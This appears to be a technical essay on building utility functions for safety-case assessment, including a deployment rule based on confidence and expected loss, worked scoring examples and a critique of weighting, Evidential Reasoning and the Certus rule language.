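A *value function* also represents what someone wants, but it only ranks outcomes that are certain. Any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good value function, but the same transformation of a utility function can change which gambles it favours. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. Getting the middle one for certain is better than an even chance of the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Squaring the numbers keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the middle one drops to 0.36 and the gamble now looks better. Abbas therefore separates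 the two steps, so that an analyst can build a value function first and then a utility function over value, which adds the person's attitude to risk.

A *weighted score* need not represent anyone's preferences at all. Barrett and colleagues propose one for deciding which defeater to investigate first, once the assessors have dealt with any that threaten the logic of the case:

score = (w1 × probability + w2 × impact) / (w3 × effort)

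Here the probability is the chance that the defeater is right, and the impact is how much confidence would rise if the assessors refuted it. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical figures for the seven-day claim, the doubt about detection has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. With all weights at 1, it scores 1.38. The doubt about whether the company would shut the system down scores 0.85, so the assessors should start with detection.

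Barrett and colleagues want teams with few resources to be able to give effort more weight by changing w3. But w3 divides every score by the same number, so changing it cannot change the order of the scores. They also warn that the impacts are about a tenth of the size of the probabilities and hardly affect the result unless someone adjusts the weights. Neither problem would be easy to see from the scores alone. Abbas objects to such measures more generally, because anyone who maximises the expected value of an arbitrary score will violate at least one of the rules that expected utility rests on.

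### Several attributes at once

Most outcomes are good in some respects and bad in others. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), which became the standard book on the subject, sets out theory and procedures for choosing between such outcomes. An analyst describes each outcome by its level on several *attributes*, such as the number of people harmed and the money gained, and then builds a multi-attribute utility function over those attributes.

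Asking about every combination of levels would take far too long. Analysts therefore look for conditions under which they can ask about one attribute at a time and combine the answers. The simplest combination is the *additive form*:

U = k1 × u1 + k2 × u2 + … + kn × un

Each u is the utility of one attribute, scaled from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The weights k add up to 1. The *multiplicative form* allows the attributes to interact:

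1 + kU = (1 + k × k1 × u1) × (1 + k × k2 × u2) × … × (1 + k × kn × un)

The extra constant k follows from the other weights, because U must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. With two attributes, the formula becomes:

U = k1 × u1 + k2 × u2 + (1 − k1 − k2) × u1 × u2

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the conditions for using these forms. Two attributes are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the trade-off between them does not depend on the levels of the others. One attribute is *utility independent* of the rest if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on those levels. With three or more attributes, the function must be additive or multiplicative if one attribute is utility independent of the others and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. With two attributes, it is enough for each to be utility independent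 of the other.

These conditions can fail. In an example from Keeney and Raiffa, a police chief is responsible for two precincts and doesn't want to appear to neglect either. How much risk he will accept on the crime rate in one precinct depends on the rate in the other, which violates utility independence.

The additive form needs a further condition, and Drużdżel's *Multi-attribute Utility Functions* gives a simple test for it. A decision-maker compares two gambles. Gamble A offers an even chance of the best level on both attributes or the worst on both. Gamble B offers an even chance of the best on the first and the worst on the second, or the reverse. Gamble A has an expected utility of 0.5 and gamble B has (k1 + k2)/2, so she is indifferent only if the weights k1 and k2 add up to 1, which is when the interaction term disappears.

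Suppose a regulator gives preventing harm a weight of 0.7 and profit a weight of 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for the interaction term. Full profit then adds 0.1 to utility when harm is at its worst, but 0.3 when there is none. The regulator prefers gamble A, with an expected utility of 0.5, to gamble B, with 0.4, because profit from a disaster means little to her. In the additive form, full profit would add the same amount whatever the harm. Drużdżel complains that people often use this form without checking whether it is a good approximation.

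### How analysts find the weights

John and Edwards (1978) review additive models in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* and call estimating the weights the most difficult part of applying them. They cover both direct questions about weights and methods that infer weights from overall judgements. Drużdżel describes three ways to estimate the weights.

In *pricing out*, the decision-maker says how much money she would exchange for a change in another attribute. Drużdżel's example is a car buyer who is indifferent between an $8,000 car that lasts six years and an $8,600 car that lasts seven, so an extra year is worth $600 to her. The cars on offer cost between $8,000 and $17,000 and last between six and twelve years. The full range in price is therefore worth $9,000 to her, and the full range in life span is worth $3,600. As shares of the $12,600 total,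 these give weights of 71% for price and 29% for life span.

Now suppose the dealer sells the $17,000 car, which lasts twelve years. The remaining cars cost $8,000 and $10,000 and last six and nine years. The range of prices is now worth $2,000 and the range of life spans $1,800, so the weights change to 53% and 47%, even though the buyer still values a year at $600. A weight depends on the range of its attribute, so nobody can sensibly answer "how important is safety compared with cost?" without knowing how much each varies between the options.

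In *swing weighting*, the decision-maker judges how much it matters to move each attribute across its range, from worst to best. She imagines an option with every attribute at its worst level and ranks the improvements from moving one attribute at a time to its best. She gives the top-ranked improvement a score of 100 and no improvement a score of 0, and places the others in between. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that add up to 1. Drużdżel doubts that people can reliably express relative importance in such numbers.

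With *lotteries*, the analyst asks the decision-maker to choose between a guaranteed outcome that is best on one attribute and worst on all the others, and a gamble between the best on everything and the worst on everything. The attribute's weight is the probability of winning the gamble at which she is indifferent between the two. This method takes account of her attitude to risk and provides a check on the additive form. If the weights from separate questions add up to 0.8 instead of 1, the attributes interact or she has answered inconsistently.

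### Why a veto has to come first

In Assurance 2.0, no amount of confidence can make up for an unsound argument. This preference is *lexicographic*, like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It therefore violates the continuity axiom.

To see why, take a sound case with 99% confidence (A), a sound case with 95% confidence (B) and an unsound case (C). An assessor who applies an absolute veto prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But she considers a gamble with any chance of C, however small, worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is simply A, which she prefers to B. No gamble meets the requirement, so a utility function cannot represent her preferences.

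A large bonus for soundness gets around this only when it is known whether each case is sound. Suppose the score of a case is its confidence, from 0 to 1, plus 2 if it is sound. As a value function, this ranks every sound case above every unsound one. But when soundness is uncertain, a case with 99% confidence and a 95% chance of being sound has an expected score of 1.90 + 0.99 = 2.89, while a case that is certainly sound but has 85% confidence scores 2.85. The higher confidence outweighs the 5% chance of unsoundness, a trade-off the veto was meant to prevent. A larger bonus makes such trade-offs rarer, but any finite bonus allows some.

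Multiplying utilities doesn't create a veto either. Abbas describes preferences in which an outcome has zero utility if any attribute is at its worst. For example, a medical outcome with the worst possible health has zero utility however much money the patient has. But zero is only the bottom of the scale, so a patient who maximises expected utility will still accept a small chance of it if the other possible outcome is good enough.

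An absolute veto therefore has to be a separate test that a case must pass before anyone applies the utility function. The test should be based on the assessors' verdict on the argument. Nobody can be certain that an argument has no hidden flaw, so a veto on any chance of unsoundness would rule out every deployment. The verdict is known once the review ends, and any doubt about whether it is correct can lower the assessors' confidence in the top claim.

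### The deployment rule

A safety case that passes the soundness test still leaves open whether to deploy the system. In the standard theory, a utility function assigns utilities to consequences, such as deaths, profits and power cuts. Confidence in a claim is a belief about the system, not a consequence of deploying it, and it enters the calculation as a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists often interpret probability as a person's degree of belief, and Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence the same way.

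Barrett and colleagues describe the decision in four stages: list the actions and their possible consequences, value the consequences, estimate their probabilities under each action, and choose the action with the greatest expected benefit. They also say that more critical systems need more confidence, but leave open how to set the threshold. It follows from their four stages in a few lines. Let

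- p be confidence in the top claim;
- q be the chance of a serious loss if the claim is false;
- L be the size of that loss;
- B be the benefit of deployment.

Suppose holding the system back brings neither gain nor loss, deployment brings B in any case, and the loss can occur only if the claim is false. The chance of the loss is then (1 − p) × q, and the expected net gain from deployment is B − (1 − p) × q × L. The company should deploy when

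(1 − p) × q × L < B

If qL is greater than B, the same condition gives the confidence that deployment requires:

p > 1 − B / (q × L)

If qL is less than B, deployment is worthwhile even if the claim is certainly false. As an example, suppose the benefit is $1 million, q is 0.1 and confidence is 99.5%, with two possible sizes of loss.

| | Loss of $1,000 million | Loss of $5,000 million |
|---|---|---|
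| Chance of the loss | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Expected loss | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Benefit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Confidence required | 99% | 99.8% |
| Decision | Deploy | Refuse |

The safety case and the confidence in it are the same in both columns, so the decision changes only because a failure would cost more in the second. The first column also matches the board that gave holding back a utility of 0.999. Its possible results are a gain of $1 million, nothing, and a net loss of $999 million, so holding back is 999/1,000 of the way from the worst to the best. Deployment has a 99.95% chance of avoiding the loss, which is above 0.999, so deployment is better. In the second column, holding back has a utility of 0.9998, which is above 99.95%, so holding back is better.

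The rule assumes that the system is harmless if the claim is true, but many claims only limit the risk. If the claim allows a chance of loss of up to r, the total chance is at most p × r + (1 − p) × q. We can use this bound to compare two strategies that Barrett and colleagues describe, making a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. They wrote the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the claim's strength and the confidence in it, but didn't specify the function.

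Suppose one developer has 99.5% confidence that its system cannot cause the $1,000 million loss, and another has 99.9% confidence that the chance of its system doing so is at most one in 10,000. If q is 0.1 for both, the expected loss is $0.5 million for the first system and at most about $0.2 million for the second, so the weaker claim makes the better case for deployment. But q may differ between the two, because a system that fails to meet even a modest claim may well be more dangerous than one that narrowly misses a strict claim.

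The rule also treats a loss of $1,000 million as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a loss of $1 million. A company that such a loss would bankrupt may see it differently. One common way to represent aversion to risk is the exponential utility function:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

Here x is the net gain and R is the person's tolerance for risk. A smaller R means more caution. If R is $500 million, deployment in the first column is as unattractive as a certain loss of about $0.6 million, even though its expected net gain is $0.5 million, so the company should now refuse. Its beliefs and the amounts of money have not changed, so the new decision comes entirely from its attitude to risk.

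A third option is to wait and gather more evidence. Suppose a perfect test could show whether the claim is true, and the company would deploy only if it was. It would expect to gain 99.5% of $1 million, or $0.995 million. Without the test, a risk-neutral company expects to gain $0.5 million in the first column and nothing in the second, so the test is worth up to about $0.5 million in the first and $1 million in the second. Disagreement among reviewers can matter here even if their average estimate stays the same, because it may indicate that more evidence would change their minds.

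### Confidence as a proxy

A function that scores a safety case directly on its confidence, its open doubts and the agreement among its reviewers is a value function over proxies, not a utility function over consequences. Proxies measure what the decision-maker cares about only indirectly. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) lists directness as one of five properties a good attribute should have, and measures of confidence lack it.

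Proxies can still be useful. In an early study that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel, all of which affect the chance of an accident. Yntema and Klem fitted a utility function for each pilot, compared its predictions with the pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations, and found the results satisfactory. The pilots knew from landing in many kinds of conditions how the proxies related to danger. But the study tested the functions against the pilots' own judgements, so a function could have predicted a pilot's choices perfectly even if the pilot misjudged the danger of low fuel.

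Under the deployment rule, ranking systems by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by expected net gain if B, q and L are the same for every system, because expected net gain then rises with p. This condition might roughly hold for successive versions of one product with the same users, but it does not hold for systems with different stakes. Suppose one system has 99.5% confidence and a possible loss of $5,000 million, while another has 95% confidence and a possible loss of $20 million. If q is 0.1 for both, their expected losses are $2.5 million and $0.1 million. If each has a benefit of $1 million, only the system with the lower confidence should go into use.

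The rule also gives the exchange rate between confidence and money, which the laws of probability could not provide. One percentage point of confidence is worth 0.01 × q × L, which is $1 million when the possible loss is $1,000 million and $5 million when it is $5,000 million. A fixed weight for confidence can therefore be right only for systems with the same qL. Adding further measures of confidence brings back the problem of double counting. In Abbas's example, a buyer who already counts the total cost of a house should not count maintenance again. Similarly, an open doubt that has already lowered p should not lower the safety case's score again.

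People also seem to be poor at weighting proxies. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, asked people to assess policies for controlling pollution. One set of questions described the policies by the cost of control and the amount of illness that pollution caused, and the other replaced illness with the level of emissions. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory would justify, and the error was large enough to lead to substantially worse choices in a simulated policy decision. The best explanation was that people weighted each objective by how important it felt, without working out how much of one they would give up for the other.

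The participants in that experiment weren't judging safety cases, but assessors could easily make the same mistake. Someone who thinks safety is extremely important may give confidence a very large weight without asking how much harm an extra percentage point would prevent. Assessors may be inclined to leave out q and L for unforeseen cyberattacks, where both are little better than guesses, but scoring confidence directly still involves an assumption about them. If assessors treat a percentage point of confidence as worth $1 million, they are assuming that a false claim would cost $100 million on average. Anyone who knows the weight can work out this figure and ask whether it is plausible.

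## Building one function over unlike assurance measures

Nobody seems to have published a complete worked utility function for safety cases, with attributes, scales, weights and a result, though several writers have done part of the work. Barrett and colleagues tell executives to choose the action with the greatest expected benefit, and give approving and refusing deployment as two possible actions. But they assign no values to the consequences, and they discuss how to communicate the risk but not the benefit.

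Bloomfield and Rushby come closest, with a formula for how much it would matter if the argument were wrong:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is confidence that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the system's risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the estimated risk without the argument. With 95% confidence and risks of $2 million and $30 million, the overall risk is $1.9 million + $1.5 million = $3.4 million. This is an expected loss, so minimising it maximises expected utility for someone who is risk-neutral and cares only about this loss. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the formula in their conclusion but do not work through an example.

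The formula has no weights to choose, because probability theory fixes how confidence and risk combine. It also fixes how confidence and testing combine, so the trade-off between them does not depend on anyone's preferences. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the probability that a system fails when called on is the probability that it has a critical fault multiplied by the probability that a faulty system fails. Early nuclear regulators seem to have given developers' assurance work no credit, and typically required tests showing fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. With 90% confidence that the system had no critical fault, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have supported the same figure. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this calculation is not fully rigorous.

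Weights are needed when a measure doesn't fit into such a formula. An early scheme by Yamamoto rates each claim from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied") and takes a weighted average. Three equally weighted subclaims rated 2, 2 and −2 give the parent claim a positive rating of 0.67, even though one of them is strongly unsatisfied. Yamamoto's ratings all measure the same thing, but a function that combines unlike measures also has to convert them to a common scale.

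### Scoring two cases

In this invented example, a company has two safety cases and wants to know which is stronger. Both are sound, so both have passed the veto, and any unresolved defeaters are doubts that the assessors have accepted.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top claim | 95% | 85% |
| Defeaters resolved | 60% | 95% |
| Expected residual loss | $2 million | $4 million |

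The company first chooses which values score 0 and 1 on each measure. Confidence runs from 50% (0) to 100% (1), defeaters from none resolved (0) to all resolved (1), and losses from $10 million (0) to nothing (1). Case A's 95% confidence then scores (95 − 50)/50 = 0.90, and its $2 million loss scores (10 − 2)/10 = 0.80. Its scores for confidence, defeaters and loss are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, and case B's are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.60.

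Next, the company multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. This additive form assumes that the measures do not interact. With weights of 0.5 for confidence and 0.25 for each of the other two measures, case A gets 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.80 and case B gets 0.74. If the company moves the larger weight from confidence to defeaters, case B scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.725. If it then narrows the confidence scale to 85% to 100%, case A scores higher again.

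| Weights (confidence, defeaters, loss) | Confidence scale | Case A | Case B | One percentage point of confidence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% to 100% | 0.80 | 0.74 | $0.4 million |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 50% to 100% | 0.725 | 0.80 | $0.2 million |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 85% to 100% | 0.667 | 0.625 | $0.67 million |

The evidence is the same in all three rows.

### Why the order changes

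The first reversal comes from the weights. On the original scales, case A leads by 0.20 on confidence and by 0.20 on loss, but trails by 0.35 on defeaters. If w is the weight on defeaters, case A's overall lead is

0.20 × (1 − w) − 0.35 × w = 0.20 − 0.55w

Case A wins whenever w, the weight on defeaters, is below about 36%. How the company divides the remaining weight between confidence and loss makes no difference, because case A's lead is the same on both. A disagreement about whether confidence should get a weight of 0.5 or 0.3 could therefore change the result only if it also changed the weight on defeaters.

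The second reversal is easier to miss because the weights stay at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The company might have a sensible reason for narrowing the scale, such as never considering a case with less than 85% confidence. But the weight of 0.25 now covers 15 percentage points instead of 50, so each point counts more than three times as much. Case A's ten-point lead previously contributed 0.05 to the difference in overall scores and now contributes 0.167, which turns its overall deficit of 0.075 into a lead of 0.042.

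To keep its preferences unchanged, the company would have to reduce the weight on confidence in proportion to the range. That weight would fall from 0.25 to three tenths of its value, 0.075, and rescaling the three weights to add up to 1 gives about 0.09, 0.61 and 0.30. Case B then wins by 0.76 to 0.67, as it did before the scale changed.

The last column of the table shows such changes by converting the weights into money. In the first row, raising confidence by one percentage point and reducing expected loss by $0.4 million each add 0.01 to the score, so the company treats them as equally good. Under the deployment rule, this amounts to assuming that a false top claim would cost $40 million on average. The other two rows imply $20 million and $67 million.

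If the candidates set the ends of the scales, adding a poor candidate can also reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for confidence, 0.4 for defeaters resolved and 0.3 for expected loss, and the better case on each measure scores 1 and the worse one 0. Case A then beats case B by 0.6 to 0.4. A third case, with 55% confidence, 60% of its defeaters resolved and an expected loss of $10 million, is no better than either on any measure and scores 0. But adding it stretches the scales for confidence and loss, which raises case B's scores on both from 0 to 0.75. Case B now beats case A by 0.85 to 0.6, although the company has learned nothing new about either. Fixing the ends before looking at the candidates prevents this.

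### Counting the same doubt more than once

The three measures in the example also overlap. Resolving a defeater usually raises confidence, so it improves two scores at once. In Barrett and colleagues' seven-day claim, refuting the doubt about detection raises confidence in the evidence for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the whole claim from 17% to 25%. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method, makes the link explicit with an argument pattern that uses the combined significance of the doubts in calculating confidence.

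This can distort a score substantially. Suppose the assessors of case A refute more defeaters, which raises the share resolved from 60% to 80% and confidence from 95% to 97%. With the second set of weights and the original scales, the gain in confidence adds 0.01 to the score and the gain in defeaters adds 0.10. If refuting a defeater matters only because it makes the top claim more likely to be true, the 0.01 already covers its full value, but the company's score rises by 0.11, eleven times as much.

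Residual loss can overlap with both of the other measures. The 40% of defeaters still open in case A are doubts that assessors have accepted, and the $2 million should already include the risk from them. Counting them in the tally too penalises the case twice. If the company calculated the $2 million by multiplying 5% doubt by a $40 million cost of being wrong, it has also counted confidence twice. Whoever builds the function therefore has to define the loss before weighting it.

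The tally is also easy to manipulate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a developer can raise the number of resolved defeaters by adding trivially different ones. If case A has resolved 12 defeaters out of 20, adding and resolving 20 trivial ones brings it to 32 out of 40, or 80%. Its score under the second set of weights rises from 0.725 to 0.825, which puts it ahead of case B. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, because people judge a hazard analysis by its method and how carefully the analysts applied it, not by how many hazards it lists.

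One argument for keeping the tally is that it may indicate how far to trust the confidence figure. Reviewers who have settled 95% of their doubts may be less likely to change their minds than reviewers who have settled 60%. But a percentage is a poor measure of this because it depends on how many doubts the reviewers raised and counts minor and serious doubts equally. A company worried about the open doubts in case A could instead ask how much each would lower confidence if it turned out to be right, and whether that drop would change its decision.

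Without the tally, case A has higher confidence and a lower expected loss, so it wins with any positive weights. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives the same order. If the residual loss is the risk when the argument is correct, and x is the risk in millions of dollars when it is not, the overall risk is 1.9 + 0.05x for case A and 3.4 + 0.15x for case B. Case A is better for every value of x if x is the same in both cases. If x differs, case A loses only when its x is more than $30 million plus three times case B's. Case B won in the table only because of the tally, which has the weakest justification for being a separate term in the function.

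### Combining grades with Evidential Reasoning

Assessors often prefer to call evidence "good" or "poor" rather than give it a number. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) describe how to combine such grades using Evidential Reasoning, a decision-analysis technique developed by Yang and Xu and related to Dempster–Shafer theory. Their prototype tool, EviCA, does the calculation.

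Evidential Reasoning starts from a tree of weighted attributes. Nair and colleagues based theirs on interviews with safety experts and on 16 checklists, from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. Their example concerns a hazard log, which a developer cites as evidence that it has identified and recorded all hazards. The weights are hypothetical:

- *Trustworthiness* (0.5) depends on the process that produced the log (0.6), the personnel (0.2) and the tools (0.2). Personnel in turn depends on competence (0.6) and independence (0.4).
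- *Appropriateness* (0.5) depends on the intent of the log (0.7) and its role in the argument (0.3).

For each attribute at the bottom of the tree, the assessor spreads her belief over a scale of grades, such as five grades from "very poor" to "excellent". She might put 50% on "good" and 50% on "excellent". As in Dempster–Shafer theory, she can leave some of her belief unassigned, or all of it if she knows nothing about the attribute.

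The method then combines these beliefs level by level, subject to four conditions. A parent attribute receives no belief in a grade that none of its children has. If all the children certainly have the same grade, so does the parent. If the children's assessments are complete and use only some of the grades, the parent's belief is limited to those grades. If any child's assessment is incomplete, the parent's is incomplete too.

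The personnel attribute can serve to illustrate the calculation, with invented beliefs. The assessor divides her belief about competence equally between "good" and "excellent". For independence, she puts 60% on "good" and leaves 40% unassigned. In its standard form, the algorithm has three steps:

1. It multiplies each belief by the attribute's weight. Competence contributes 0.30 to each of its two grades and independence contributes 0.24 to "good". The remainder, 0.40 for competence and 0.76 for independence, stays open.
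2. It multiplies every part of one assessment by every part of the other. A grade paired with itself or with an open part counts towards that grade. The algorithm discards pairs of different grades, because they conflict.
3. It removes the part that is open only because the weights are less than 1, and rescales the rest to 100%.

The result for personnel is 33% "excellent", 58% "good" and 9% unassigned. A plain weighted average would give 30%, 54% and 16%, so the algorithm leaves less belief unassigned.

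This result is still not a utility. Nair and colleagues' account of Evidential Reasoning includes weights and beliefs but does not assign utilities to the grades, and without them it can be unclear which of two assessments is better. For example, a second team might be rated "good" with certainty. If the five grades are equally spaced from 0 to 1, "good" has a utility of 0.75. The first team's expected utility is then between 0.76 and 0.86, depending on where the unassigned 9% belongs, so the first team is better. But someone who sees little difference between "good" and "excellent" might give "good" a utility of 0.9. With the same beliefs about the teams, the first team's expected utility is then between 0.85 and 0.94, so either team could be better.

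The tree can also hide a serious weakness, because multiplying the weights along its branches gives competence only about 6% of the total (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6). A hazard log by incompetent analysts could still get a good overall grade if everything else about it looked fine. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the method assesses soundness and strength of evidence together, whereas Assurance 2.0 would settle soundness first. EviCA's attributes cover only the quality of evidence, so a company would still have to combine the result with residual loss and any other measures.

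Nair and colleagues evaluated EviCA with the Technology Acceptance Model, which measures whether people find a tool useful and easy to use, so favourable answers would not show that EviCA's grades are accurate. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), later used Evidential Reasoning to score a partly software-generated safety case for the emergency braking of a remote-controlled car. The software was their own, and their weights came from expert intuition.

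### Replacing weights with written rules

It is not obvious from a weight of 6% what happens when the analysts are incompetent. Diemert and Weber (2025) propose Certus, a small programming language in which the assessor writes such consequences as rules, without explicit weights. The assessor describes confidence in words such as "low" or "very high", and each word stands for a fuzzy set, a set to which a number can belong partially. In one example, "high" fully includes confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and partially includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9.

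For each step of the argument, the assessor lists conditions in order, with a result for each. One of Diemert and Weber's rules takes two premises. If either premise overlaps with "low" or "very low", the conclusion gets that grade, and otherwise it is "high". Unlike in a weighted sum, a strong premise cannot make up for a weak one under this rule. A company could use the same approach to write a rule that a hazard log by incompetent analysts is never better than "poor".

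Writing a rule for every step would be tedious, so Certus also has a ready-made one called FUSE. It numbers the grades from 0 ("zero") to 6 ("certain"), averages them and rounds down, counting defeaters as negative. For example, "medium" (3) and "very low" (1) average 2, which is "low". FUSE therefore does use weights, though equal ones, and it assumes that the grades are equally spaced. Because it rounds down, improving a premise can leave the result unchanged. Two "medium" premises give "medium", and so do one "medium" and one "high", because 3.5 rounds down to 3.

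Users can discover this because Certus expands FUSE into a full list of conditions and results before applying it. A developer who wondered why better evidence had not helped could find the responsible line in that list. A reader can check the arithmetic of a weighted sum, but has to work out what it implies for each combination of inputs.

Diemert and Weber use Certus to derive confidence in a claim from the evidence, subclaims and defeaters below it. In principle, Certus could also apply rules to confidence, residual loss and disagreement among reviewers. It outputs a grade of confidence, so a company would still need a rule for deciding whether to deploy.

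### Choosing which doubt to investigate

Barrett and colleagues give the most explicit formula for combining unlike quantities. They schedule work on defeaters using a score equal to the sum of weighted probability and weighted impact, divided by weighted effort. Before using the score, assessors deal with the defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument and those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be right.

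Barrett and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to help choose the weights, but the analysis could not change the order of the two doubts in their example.

| | Doubt about detection | Doubt about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the doubt is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gain in confidence if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort to investigate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score with all weights at 1 | 1.38 | 0.85 |

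The weight on effort does not affect the ranking. The other two weights can change the size of the gap, but the doubt about detection ranks first under any positive weights because it is more probable, has the greater impact and takes less effort to investigate. Its score is between 1.5 and 3.6 times as high as the other doubt's. The example shows how to calculate the score but gives no evidence about whether the weights are good.

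Raising effort to a power would let a team express how scarce its resources are. For example, a third, invented doubt might have a probability of 0.40, an impact of 0.10 and an effort of 0.3. With effort unchanged, this doubt scores 1.67 and ranks above the doubt about detection. Taking the square root of effort makes effort matter less, so the third doubt scores 0.91 and ranks below the doubt about detection, which scores 1.07. A short-staffed team would leave effort unchanged and start with the quick investigation, while a well-staffed team would use the square root and start with the more worrying doubt, as Barrett and colleagues intended.

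The numerator has a separate problem. It adds the probability that a doubt is right to the confidence gained if it is wrong, though only one of these can happen. The gain of 0.08 from the doubt about detection has a 25% chance of occurring, so its expected value is 0.02. A utility function would treat the two outcomes as alternatives:

expected value = P × (value of finding a real flaw) + (1 − P) × (value of ruling one out)

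Dividing this by the effort in hours or money gives the expected return on an investigation. The values of finding a flaw and of ruling one out depend on what the team would do next. Finding a flaw might prevent a dangerous deployment, while ruling one out is worth little if the company would have deployed the system anyway. Even this version treats the doubts as independent, and Barrett and colleagues point out that they often are not. One evaluation may settle two doubts, or a change that resolves one may make the other irrelevant.

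### How much work these methods take

Most of the work is in producing the inputs. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that an argument with roughly 350 nodes takes about 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with a Dempster–Shafer method. They assume that software supplies a default for four steps in five. Diemert's earlier work on Certus gives this some support, since 21% of the steps there needed their own rule.

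Without its ready-made rules, Certus would be by far the slowest of the three methods. The version in the 2026 study has nine grades, so a complete rule covers 81 combinations for two premises and 729 for three. Writing out every rule would take 10,141 decisions and about 270 hours, compared with 18 hours for the Bayesian network and 34 for the Dempster–Shafer method. Diemert and Weber call this case extreme because Certus provides the ready-made rules to prevent it.

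The differences between the 13, 14 and 26 hours depend heavily on the time assumed for judging evidence. The model argument has 132 items of evidence, which at five minutes each take 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 11 of the 14 for the Bayesian network. The Dempster–Shafer method needs two judgements per item, or ten minutes, so evidence takes 22 of its 26 hours. If each judgement took one minute, the totals would drop to about 4, 5 and 8 hours. Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, therefore has too small a lead to mean much.

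None of these estimates includes combining confidence with other measures. In the two-case example, combining them took only eight more numbers: the two ends of each of the three scales, and two weights, since the third follows from the others. A company can also reuse the scales and weights for every case it compares, but it has to assess confidence separately for each case.

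## One overall score or several separate findings

Choosing eight extra numbers takes little work, so effort is a weak reason not to combine the measures. Bloomfield and Rushby object instead that confidence is a human judgement, which evaluators should base on things they can measure but which no single attribute or measurement can replace.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a safety case should give *indefeasible* justification for deployment, meaning that the evaluators have considered and countered doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A case can fall short of this because its argument has a gap, because nobody looked hard for objections, or because the known doubts add up to too much risk. Avoiding one of these problems is little evidence of avoiding the others, so Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to examine the positive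 case, the objections to it and the residual doubts separately.

They still expect her to reach an overall assessment at the end. They accept a single verdict, then, but not a single measurement.

### The order of assessment

Evaluators using Assurance 2.0 can check, in any order, validity, whether the subclaims in each step entail the claim above them, and the state of the defeaters. They then judge soundness, which also requires any residual doubts to be negligible.

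They calculate a probability for the top claim only after that. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods in Graydon and Holloway's study gave implausible results because people were using them both to measure confidence and to check the logic, a task to which probability is poorly suited.

However, it is useful for comparing sound cases. In the aircraft software standard DO-178C, levels A to C call for both high-level and low-level requirements, while the less rigorous level D calls for only high-level ones. A level D case can be sound and is cheaper to produce, but it deserves less confidence because it involves a bigger leap from the requirements to the code. Bloomfield and Rushby want to use probabilities to weigh confidence against cost in such cases, so they accept trade-offs once an argument is sound.

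Bloomfield and Rushby treat residual doubts differently. One of their examples is a system that can tolerate two faults but always has some chance of a third. The developer could include this doubt in the argument as an assumption with a probability, which would slightly lower the calculated confidence, or leave it as an open defeater that someone has to accept explicitly. They prefer the open defeater because it makes the concern more visible. They make a similar point about people checking software warnings by hand. If assessors slightly lower their confidence in each item of evidence to allow for human error, nobody may notice how much the errors could add up to.

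As a result, the calculated probability leaves out the residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby justify this by requiring the risk from those doubts to be insignificant, and they derive a limit on how much the doubts could matter. If C is the top claim and the argument is otherwise in order,

P(not C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts are about whether a step has left something out, such as the third fault. Evidential doubts are about the evidence, and interior doubts are about whether a line of reasoning applies to this system. If the probabilities for these three kinds of doubt are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, they add up to 3.5%, so a calculated confidence of 95% could be as low as 91.5%. An executive who saw only the 95% would not know this.

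### Sentencing statements and visual summaries

The evaluation ends with a *sentencing statement*, in which the evaluator gives a verdict and the reasons for it. She can judge the system adequately safe, judge it unsafe, or find the case insufficient for a judgement. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's suggested headings, she declares that she:

- understands the system, and the context and criticality of the decision;
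- finds a clear thread of reasoning from the evidence to the claim;
- considers the evidence sufficient or insufficient;
- has actively explored doubts, and knows what evidence could disprove her judgement;
- has considered and addressed biases and fallacies.

She should also explain how the top claim relates to the criteria for deployment. The statement makes one person answerable for the verdict and records what she looked at. But none of the headings covers how much residual risk she would accept in return for higher confidence, or how close she came to the opposite verdict.

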